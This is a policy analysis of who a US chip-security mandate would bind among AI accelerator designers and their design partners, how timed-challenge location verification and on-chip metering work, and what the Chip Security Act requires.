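The evidence for each company's chip partners varies in strength. Broadcom and Marvell have confirmed their work for Google in filings, and OpenAI has confirmed Broadcom's work on Jalapeño. The trade press and analysts are the sources for Marvell's link to Maia and MediaTek's share of the TPU. Tom's Hardware names only Marvell as Amazon's partner, leaving out Alchip. Published dates also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 InvestorPlace expected OpenAI to deploy its first chip in 2027, but deployment had started by the autumn of 2026.

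Meta uses MTIA mainly for inference and trains its largest models on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also built Jalapeño for inference. A mandate that dealt only with training might not cover either company's chip at first. It would need a way to cover them later, because a chip optimised for one kind of work can often do the other.

### What the recent contracts change

Several large agreements in 2026 tied designers and partners more closely, but none reduced the number of companies a mandate might have to bind.

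**Google and Broadcom.** One sentence in the April filing covers both the TPU agreement and the agreement on components for Google's AI racks, and it ends with "through up to 2031". InvestorPlace reported that Broadcom would develop TPUs until 2031. The filing can be read that way, but the date may apply only to the components, and "up to" makes it a maximum. The filing doesn't say that Broadcom will be the only supplier. The agreement makes Broadcom likely to remain one of Google's partners for years, but Google can add others and did so within four months by signing with Marvell.

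Google's agreement with Marvell adds a partner without replacing any of Google's existing ones. As part of the agreement, Marvell gave Google a warrant, which is a right to buy up to about 59 million Marvell shares at a fixed price. A small part of the warrant becomes usable over the first year. The rest is divided into 240 equal portions, and Google earns one for every $500 million it spends on Marvell's custom products, so it would have to spend $120 billion by early 2033 to earn them all. The filing calls these purchases discretionary, so the warrant gives Google a strong reason to buy from Marvell but doesn't oblige it to.

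In April 2026 Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership to 2029, starting with more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, left Meta's board to advise the company on its chip strategy. The agreement makes Broadcom a fairly dependable stand-in for Meta under a chip-level mandate until 2029. Tan's new role also suggests that a partner can have some say in a designer's plans, though Meta can ignore his advice.

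Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell in March 2026. The companies also agreed to connect Marvell's custom chips to Nvidia's systems through NVLink Fusion, a platform that lets customers build partly custom systems around Nvidia's fast links between chips (Photonics Online, *NVIDIA AI Ecosystem Expands As Marvell Joins Forces Through NVLink Fusion*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* (2026) notes that Nvidia could then earn money even from racks where custom chips had replaced its GPUs. Marvell remains a separate company, so the deal does not change the number of designers a mandate must bind.

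Nvidia's links between chips could let a mandate on Nvidia affect other designers' systems to some extent. Amazon plans to support NVLink Fusion in Trainium4, and a limit on traffic between chips might be enforced through Nvidia's part of the connection. But Nvidia could not sign firmware for a Trainium chip or vouch for what it was running unless Amazon gave it the keys. Designers can also use other links. Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors that leading customers had moved towards connections based on Ethernet, an open standard, according to MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

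### Could a mandate bind the design partners instead?

Binding partners is attractive because one partner can serve many designers. Tom's Hardware counts six confirmed customers for Broadcom's custom accelerators, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, the Chinese company ByteDance and the Japanese company Fujitsu. An American mandate on designers would have little direct power over ByteDance, but a mandate on Broadcom, an American company, could stop Broadcom from supplying ByteDance with a chip that lacked the required feature.

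Partners also learn about new chips early. MarketBeat reports that Marvell expects production for a new "tier-one" accelerator customer to start growing in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which begins around August 2027. The report does not name the customer, but Marvell knows who it is. If partners had to report their customers and production orders, a regulator could learn of a new designer before its first chips reached a data centre.

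Supporters of this approach can cite Tom's Hardware, which said in May 2026 that Broadcom and Marvell together controlled roughly 95% of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips. If that were right, two American companies could stand in for nearly all the designers of custom chips. But Tom's Hardware gives no source for the figure and does not say whether it measures revenue, chips or projects.

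Other estimates are lower. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, projected in January 2026 that Broadcom would have 60% of custom-chip design services by 2027. InvestorPlace gives the same figure and says Marvell is aiming for 20–25%, so the two would have only 80–85% together even if Marvell reached its target. Kuo's forecast for MediaTek is even harder to reconcile with 95%. He expects Google to take delivery of 8 to 9 million TPUs in 2027, and at 45–50%, MediaTek's share would be 3.6 to 4.5 million. If that were only 5% of all custom AI chips, the industry would be shipping more than 70 million a year. The 95% figure may have been roughly right before MediaTek's work on TPUs grew, but it is a poor basis for a law that would take effect in 2027 or later.

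Marvell also has a much smaller share of this business than some reports imply. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company projected up to $11 billion in revenue from custom AI chips in 2026, but that figure must include much more than custom chips. Marvell's total revenue from all products was $3.2 billion in the quarter that ended in autumn 2026, and MarketBeat reports that the company expects its custom business to more than double in fiscal 2028 and pass $12 billion in fiscal 2029. Broadcom, by comparison, expects $58 billion from AI semiconductors in 2026, including networking.

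Even if the 95% figure were correct, binding Broadcom and Marvell instead of Google and Amazon would still leave the government with three companies to bind, including Nvidia. Custom chips from Google and Amazon made up about 24% of the tracked stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. If Broadcom and Marvell had helped with 95% of that capacity, a mandate on them and Nvidia would have covered about 89% of the stock, compared with about 90% for a mandate on Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

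MediaTek's role weakens the case for binding the partners instead of the designers. In the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia and Google designed nearly 88% of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped. Suppose those shares stayed the same and MediaTek supplied half of Google's share. A mandate on Nvidia and Google would still cover 88%, while a mandate on Nvidia and Broadcom would cover about 75%, plus whatever Broadcom made for smaller designers. The government would have to bind MediaTek as well to close most of the gap.

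The same is true of the five programmes in the table. A mandate on every designer would bind Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Binding every known partner instead would only reduce the number of companies from five to four (Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek and Alchip). All five designers are American, but MediaTek and Alchip are Taiwanese, so an American government would find it harder to inspect those two or take them to court.

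A rule that covered only some partners would also be easy to avoid. Google could give more of its work to a company the rule didn't cover, and it may already be moving work between partners for commercial reasons. In November 2026 Kuo reported that Google had cut its planned 2027 deliveries of the 8i, the Broadcom version, by about a million chips, or 20%, and would rely more on MediaTek's 8t. Trading Center's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom* notes that Google has not announced any such change. If Kuo's report is correct, Google made the cut only seven months after Broadcom disclosed their long-term agreement.

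A designer that leaves Broadcom needs another partner that has already secured enough wafers, packaging, circuit-board materials and memory, and finding one could take time when supplies are short. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028*, describes how the three partners compete for these supplies as well as for designs. A mandate on partners might therefore work for a few years. After that, a large designer could stop using a partner and do the work in-house, where the mandate would not reach it. Amazon already does much of this work through Annapurna, and Nvidia does its own physical design.

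Control of the firmware signing keys is a more basic problem. A government could require Broadcom to include a security block in every chip it lays out, and inspectors could check the layout. But the block would be of little use if Broadcom's customer, the chip's designer, then signed firmware that never switched it on. Holding Broadcom responsible for that would mean punishing it for decisions its customer made, possibly long after the sale.

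The partners are better suited to a supporting role. The law could make the designer responsible for the feature and the firmware that operates it, and bar any partner from supplying a chip until the designer has shown that the feature works. Broadcom, Marvell and any other partner within the law's reach would also have to keep records of their orders. A designer that changed partners would still have the same duty.

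A similar check at the foundry would involve even fewer companies, since TSMC makes the chips for all five of the largest programmes. TSMC could refuse an order that lacked proof of approval. But it would know even less than Broadcom about the firmware the chips would run, and someone else would still have to be responsible for that firmware.

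## What would each designer have to build, and how much of it exists?

Nvidia could add a basic form of location verification to its recent GPUs with a software update, because these chips already have protected keys and can sign statements about themselves. Other designers may be able to do the same, but each would have to write and test its own version, and some might have to change their chips first. Every designer, including Nvidia, would need new chips for tamper-resistant meters and built-in limits.

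### Measuring distance by delay

GPS may seem the obvious way to locate a chip. However, its signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. When the chip is made or sold, the designer enters its public key in a register, along with the place where the chip is supposed to be. The matching private key never leaves the chip.
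2. A landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key. The number is different each time, so nobody can record an old reply and replay it.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

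The last step relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In a round-trip time *t*, a signal with speed *v* covers at most *v* × *t*, and the chip can be no further away than half of that:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km from the server.

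Suppose a buyer has permission to use a chip in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A reply within 5 milliseconds would place the chip within 500 km of the server and rule out Shenzhen. With several landmark servers, each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

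Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because cables rarely run in straight lines, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. If a chip in Singapore suddenly takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the authorities have a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

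The verifier can tighten the limit by subtracting the time the chip spends on the signature. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the maximum distance falls from 1,000 km to 600 km. But the verifier must then know the shortest possible signing time for that chip model, because each millisecond subtracted in error takes 100 km off the limit and could make a distant chip appear close. The limit also depends on the signal's speed. Radio travels through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious verifier would use that speed and accept a limit of 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply.

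El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that even in the best conditions the method could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km. A signal in fibre travels 20 km and back in only 0.2 milliseconds. That precision is enough to show that a chip has moved from Singapore to China, but it may not distinguish between two data centres in the same region.

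### What the method needs

The chip needs a private key that its owner cannot copy. It also needs attestation, so that the verifier knows a reply came from genuine software on a genuine chip. Its firmware must be updatable, because somebody has to add the function that answers challenges and fix any flaws found later. The accelerator in a typical server has no internet connection of its own, so software on the host processor must relay messages between the chip and the verifier.

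Outside the chip, the method needs landmark servers, a register of chips and an authority that can follow up suspicious results. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the researchers Brass and Aarne estimated that "several dozen" servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Their own report, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, stresses that any method has to withstand owners who may have a strong motive to give false information. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation.)

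Even if the estimate is far too low, the method would not be expensive by the industry's standards. If each of six chip families needed its own system, and each system cost ten times the estimate, the total would be $60 million, about the price of 2,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Designers are more likely to object to the engineers' time, the delay to their products and the risk of introducing a security flaw than to the cost.

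### What a location check can miss

A smuggler who moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen couldn't hide the move by leaving a small computer in Singapore to relay the server's messages, because the messages would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. But if the smuggler could extract the chip's private key, the computer could sign the replies itself, and the chip would appear to still be in Singapore.

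Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead. El Español attributes such fingerprints to microscopic manufacturing differences, which exist even between chips of the same model. In small-scale tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. Tests of that size can't show how often it would confuse two chips among millions, and researchers would probably have to repeat the work for each chip family.

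The check also fails when a chip is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the check gives little information during shipping and warehousing, before the chip is installed. A mandate would have to set how long a chip may go without responding before its owner must explain why. A short limit would produce many false alarms, while a long one would give smugglers time to move the chip and resell it.

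Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, which is a serious limitation for any rule about users. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that tracking chips at scale would take vast infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of several dozen servers. Its claim that the system would depend on international cooperation is more convincing, since somebody has to visit the data centre when a chip gives the wrong answer.

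### How much each chip family already has

The best evidence is for Nvidia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the H100's root of trust, which accepts only signed firmware. It relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the GPU at manufacture. The chip can also produce attestation reports, which a protected area of the server's main processor verifies. AI Frontiers concluded in May 2025 that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to add location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration on an H100. Nvidia has since developed its own optional location software, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

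The same taxonomy compares the security features of processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, but not those of any custom chip. In the table below, "not checked" marks features that neither this comparison nor the news reports cover. A chip may well have a feature marked this way, and its designer may have documented it.

| Chip family | Protected key and signed firmware | Attestation | Location checks |
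|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Present on the H100 | Present on the H100 and expanded on Blackwell | Optional software planned for Blackwell first; Nvidia was exploring support for older Hopper and Ampere chips |
| AMD Instinct | Not checked | Not checked for the accelerator; AMD's server processors have it | Not checked |
| Google TPU | Not checked | Not checked; a version for confidential computing is due in 2027 | Google tracks its in-house chips, according to Reuters; method not checked |
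| Amazon Trainium, Microsoft Maia, Meta MTIA | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

AMD makes both accelerators and server processors. Its better-known security technology, SEV-SNP, is in the processors, where it isolates virtual machines (software copies of a computer that share one physical machine) and can attest to their state. A regulator might misread "AMD chips support attestation" to mean that an Instinct accelerator can answer a location challenge with its own key. If only the host processor can sign, the check locates the host, and somebody could move the accelerator to another server without the verifier noticing.

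At least one custom chip, Google's planned TPU 8tx, will probably have much of the necessary security hardware. Customers for confidential computing normally want proof that the protection is switched on, so the 8tx will probably support attestation. The 8tx is a reconfigured 8t, so the ordinary 8t may already contain some of the same circuits, though this is only an inference.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracks its in-house chips. Google evidently finds it practical to track a very large fleet, which weakens any claim that location checks are unworkable for custom chips. But a company that tracks its own chips doesn't need to secure the system against its own tampering. If Google holds the keys, runs the servers and keeps the records, an outsider has to trust Google's account of where the chips are.

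To turn its internal tracking into evidence, Google would have to register the chips' public keys with the verifier and let the chips respond to servers that Google doesn't control. The system would also have to work in other companies' buildings, since OpenAI is reportedly buying TPUs outright. But Google's existing methods may depend on access to its own networks and staff.

### Software updates and new silicon

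*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a working prototype or production system exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" ideas have no clear route to a product. The table gives the paper's ratings for five features that a chip-level mandate might require.

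| Feature | What existing hardware might support | What would need new silicon | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signed replies to timed challenges | Stronger protection against tampering | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware |
| Attestation of AI work | Statements about small, self-contained tasks | Protection against a state with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
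| Usage metering | Readings from existing performance counters | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches | Little that would withstand tampering | Circuits that stop the chip when its permission runs out | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits | Limits on cluster size outside the chip | Limits on traffic built into the chip | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |

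The rating for location software may be too low for Nvidia. The company demonstrated its software privately before release, according to TRT World, and a working prototype is enough for the top rating on the taxonomy's scale. The rating may be too high for other designers, because the taxonomy rates each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented version, so one company's progress can raise the rating even if no other company has started.

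The taxonomy, relying on earlier research, says that confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs did not yet support work spread over many chips. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips at once, so a developer would be unable to use attestation to prove what a whole training run involved. This limitation matters less for location verification, because each chip's location can be verified separately.

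Metering is one case where a software update is a poor substitute for new hardware. Nvidia designed the H100's performance counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so an owner who gained control of the firmware might be able to falsify the count. According to the taxonomy, these counters are useful mainly for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow.

Two proposed designs would be harder to defeat. In one, by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. Each block has a usage allowance and stops its piece of logic when the allowance runs out, unless it receives a new signed licence. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable a great many blocks, but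 all of them would be physically exposed on the chip's surface.

The other design puts a separate "guarantee processor" and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data going in or out of the AI chip passes through this processor, which can count operations and enforce a licence. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single flaw could defeat the whole system. Nobody has yet published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

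The choice between these designs also affects how much work several designers would have. Petrie's blocks depend closely on the chip's architecture, because engineers must decide which logic each block controls, and a TPU is organised very differently from a GPU. A guarantee processor deals mainly with the data that enters and leaves the chip, so more of its design could be reused, though it would still have to keep up with each chip's memory and network connections.

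The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough. Those 4 years for adoption may be too pessimistic, because if total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold after a given date would make up about 85% of the total after two years (1 − 1/2.6<sup>2</sup>).

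That calculation assumes every designer starts on the same day. If Nvidia were ready in 2029 and Google in 2031, all the TPUs Google made in between would lack the feature for as long as they remained in use. A mandate could set a common deadline, but the government would then have to either choose a date the slowest designer could meet or stop that designer from using its new chips.

### What several designers add to the work

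Adding designers increases only part of the work. The same landmark servers can challenge Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and one register can hold the keys for both. Each designer must separately put keys into its chips, write the firmware that signs replies, connect it to the software on the host processor and measure how long a signature takes. Someone outside the company then has to check the result.

The number of designers is only a rough guide to the number of checks. Nvidia's Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations differ in their security features, so a mandate on Nvidia alone would involve several architectures. The two versions of Google's eighth-generation TPU reportedly have different design partners. Each additional designer adds more architectures, another engineering team, another set of confidential documents and another group of people with access to signing keys.

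One inspection per chip would not be enough either. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, had a succession of security flaws after its release, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Attackers can also learn secrets from a chip's power consumption or small differences in timing, without breaking the encryption. Firmware updates fix some of these problems but can introduce others, so auditors would have to examine important updates as well as new chips.

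The benefit of each additional audit falls quickly. At the end of 2025, adding Google to a mandate on Nvidia would have raised coverage of the tracked stock by about 18 percentage points. AMD and Amazon would have added about 6 points each, and Microsoft and Meta less. Yet auditing a small designer's first chip could take as long as auditing a TPU, or longer if the designer had never built attestation.

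A legislator could save some work by requiring a result without prescribing the method. An early draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee, refers only to location verification with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". Designers could then choose methods that suit their products, but regulators would have to decide whether those methods were equally reliable.

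Such variety has good technical reasons. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says no single approach works best everywhere, because chips differ in the precision they need and in how much power and money their makers can spend on it. It describes a local method in which neighbouring systems keep checking that they are still together, so a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This might suit custom chips that stay in large fixed clusters, but it wouldn't show where the cluster was unless at least one member had a verified location.

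An independent company could also take over part of the work. El Español reports that Lucid Computing is developing "sovereignty certificates", which would record where a chip was at a particular time and how the system had confirmed the chip's identity. One such service might issue the same kind of certificate for chips from many designers. Each designer would still have to supply a trustworthy key and a way to reach it.

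### What a shared root of trust could save

Designers could reduce the repeated work by using the same root of trust. Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source designs, so anyone may inspect them and build them into a chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues recommend using such a design for the guarantee processor, because the public could then audit the part that determines whether a claim is true.

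If every major accelerator contained Caliptra, auditors could study its core design once, and a flaw that one company found could be fixed for all of them. If the designers also agreed on a common format for signed replies, the landmark servers could use one protocol.

The saving depends on how much of an audit concerns the shared part. If reviewing a root of trust takes *r* days and reviewing how a chip uses it takes *g* days, *n* chip families with separate designs need *n*(*r* + *g*) days of review. With a shared design, they need *r* + *n* × *g*. For six families with *r* equal to *g*, sharing reduces the total by about 42%. The reduction would be much smaller if most of the work were in reviewing how each chip uses the root of trust.

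Much of the difficulty lies there. An inspector who trusts the published design must still verify that the factory built it correctly and that no other circuit can read the private key. Caliptra could confirm which firmware the chip had loaded, but the designer would still decide which firmware to sign, and that firmware might contain a mistake or a deliberate way around the check. A meter would also need reliable readings from the parts of the chip that do the calculations, which a root of trust does not provide by itself.

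With a shared design, a single method of extracting keys could also make chips from several designers vulnerable at once. Some cryptographic functions are fixed in hardware, so if an algorithm became unsafe, the only remedy might be to replace the chips. Separate designs are more expensive to audit but less likely to fail at the same time.

A new root of trust would not help chips already in use, because it cannot be added to finished silicon. For these chips, designers could agree on a common message format without changing the hardware. Any chip with a protected key and suitable firmware could then respond to the same landmark server, with or without Caliptra. This would save less work in auditing the hardware, but it could happen much sooner.

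### The cost compared with inspections

Governments could avoid most of this engineering by sending inspectors to count chips, which wouldn't require the designers to change anything. But inspections take a lot of labour, and a chip could disappear the day after the visit.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who compared five groups of methods for CSET with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The groups were physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed challenges of the kind described above met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. IAPS likewise warns that an owner could stage a video inspection or fake the video feed with AI.

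The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect in each. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed challenges in any scenario. This is stronger evidence than a comparison based on one set of assumptions, but it is still a simulation. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, and Feldgoise says the existing estimates are very uncertain because they depend on the cases investigators have discovered.

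Also, the comparison was made for export controls. Either method would probably find fewer diverted chips for the same money among custom chips that stay with their designers.

Small designers have a further disadvantage, because most of the cost of timed challenges is incurred before any chip answers one. If the software for one chip family cost $1 million, that would be $1 per chip for a designer with a million chips and $100 per chip for a designer with 10,000. Even $100 is little compared with the price of an accelerator. But if all 10,000 chips were in two or three buildings, a regulator might get more from a few visits than from new security firmware.

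Feldgoise recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, initially accept any method that meets the four criteria. Under such a rule, Nvidia could use timed challenges for chips spread around the world, while a designer with a small fleet could open its buildings to inspectors. He also sees inspections as a useful supplement to timed challenges, especially to follow up on suspicious results. IAPS proposes a similar combination, in which a timing anomaly would trigger a video or on-site inspection.

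## Whom do the American bills and rules bind?

The Chip Security Act, the main American proposal for a chip-level mandate, doesn't name Nvidia or any other company. It would apply to all data-centre AI chips above a performance threshold, including Google's and Amazon's main chips, but only if they go abroad. A company could often comply by counting its chips instead of adding a feature to them.

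### The bill's progress

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the official entry reproduced in The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. The page lists no vote by the full House on the separate bill.

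Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Each chamber writes its own version, and negotiators merge the two. Huizenga offered the chip bill as an amendment to the House version in late June 2026. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reported in July that the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212.

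That version probably didn't include Huizenga's amendment. In November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said he wanted the final bill to include provisions "currently in the Senate version". His wording suggests that only one chamber had adopted them.

The Senate's committee sent its own defence bill to the full chamber on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *S. 4784*, 2026). A month later, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website, reported that the Senate's leaders on the bill would add the Chip Security Act through a package of late changes. The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop companies from selling the most advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking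 equipment. Chow called the move an escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The full Senate may never have passed that version. Democrats voted against opening debate in July, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

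On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three bills in the final defence package. Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, had given the last approval needed the day before. Nobody had yet published the final text, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. Donald Trump had not publicly endorsed the bills by late November, though his officials had helped word two of them.

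Eastland's sources said the bills had undergone "minimal changes", so Huizenga's June amendment is probably a good guide to the final text. It differs from earlier versions in several ways:

| Version | First deadline | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Security mechanisms must verify a chip's location; no list of accepted methods |
| Draft, July 2025 | One year | Adds a list of accepted methods; no kill switches |
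| Committee version, March 2026 | One year | Commerce must require companies to report failed checks |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | One year | Commerce may require those reports but doesn't have to |
| Final defence bill, December 2026 | Unpublished as of 4 December | Few changes, according to people familiar with the talks |

The Senate's separate bill originally defined a chip security mechanism in the same words as the House's. The text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, and the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) both define it as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. Press reports on the Senate's later version describe its purpose but not its wording.

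### Who would have to do what

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Huizenga's June text, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that every covered chip that goes abroad is secured by a mechanism allowing "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the department adds.

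The amendment attaches this duty to the chip but doesn't say which company must carry it out. Commerce would have to ask the public which "categories of persons" its regulations should bind. A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the duty would probably fall first on the exporter, as most export rules do.

The exporter and the designer are often different companies. A server maker that buys Nvidia GPUs in California, builds them into racks and ships them to Malaysia would be the exporter, but it couldn't sign firmware for Nvidia's chips. It would need Nvidia's help to comply if Commerce insisted on timed challenges, but not if Commerce accepted regular inspections.

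Foundries are exempt from the security requirement unless they also design the chip, so TSMC would be exempt for the TPUs it makes. The amendment doesn't mention design partners such as Broadcom, but Broadcom might still have duties as the exporter if it shipped TPUs abroad itself.

It accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has permission to use the chips
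- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the department trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- timed challenges from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Only the third necessarily involves the chip. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Under the June text, a company could send someone to count the chips instead of tagging them.

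Commerce could also vary its requirements by region and company. It might demand timed challenges from distributors in countries where smugglers are active, and accept a signed inventory from a hyperscaler with its own guarded buildings.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. The criticism is fair, but "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations.

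The duty to provide information could reach many more companies than the duty to secure chips. Commerce may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and to maintain that record it may demand information from anyone involved in an exported chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. That would include Broadcom and TSMC. Under the House Rules Committee's draft of July 2025, Commerce could demand this information only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation. Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep the record, because it could later help verify a treaty.

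The proposed duty to report problems has become stricter but less certain to take effect. Under the July 2025 draft, a company with an export licence would have had to report "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands without permission or undergone tampering. Under the 2026 versions, a report would be due whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted the chip, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding could therefore require a report. The March version made this duty compulsory, but under the June amendment the final regulations "may" include it.

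If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the June text would set these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final regulations and first requirements | One year | December 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | Two years | December 2028 |
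| Latest date for requiring improvements after that review | Two more years | December 2030 |

Rehman considers these deadlines dangerously long and notes that the first requirement was originally due after 180 days. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. Nvidia, which already has location software, could probably meet a six-month deadline. A company that had never written such firmware might have had to rely on audits. The first stage covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law is enacted.

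The 2026 versions of the bill say that Commerce "may" later require any enhanced mechanism it finds appropriate, whereas the May 2025 version said "shall". The June text also excludes from its directions to Commerce, at any stage, any requirement for a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

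Because of these exclusions, the Act cannot serve as a basis for the more ambitious mandates. An off-switch is designed to hinder a chip, and most designers would need new silicon for a tamper-resistant meter. The tracked changes in the July 2025 draft still show a plan for Commerce to study how to verify what a chip is working on and how to change the way illicitly acquired chips function. The June 2026 text includes neither study, though it allows the department to study other methods. It also does not change the department's existing powers, so a future government could try to impose stricter requirements under other export laws.

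Commerce could waive the Act's requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American companies' competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. If Huawei won many customers abroad because buyers disliked tracked chips, for example, the department could cite those sales as part of its case.

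### Performance instead of brand

The June text covers products in several categories on the American export-control list, above all 3A090 (advanced AI chips) and 4A090 (computers that contain them). It also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". A chip's category depends on its performance, so the text can cover custom chips as well as GPUs.

The first part of the test is total processing performance (TPP):

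TPP = *o* × *b*

Here *o* is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and *b* is the bit length of those operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its score is the highest result. Multiplying by the bit length stops designers from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed for more precise, slower arithmetic.

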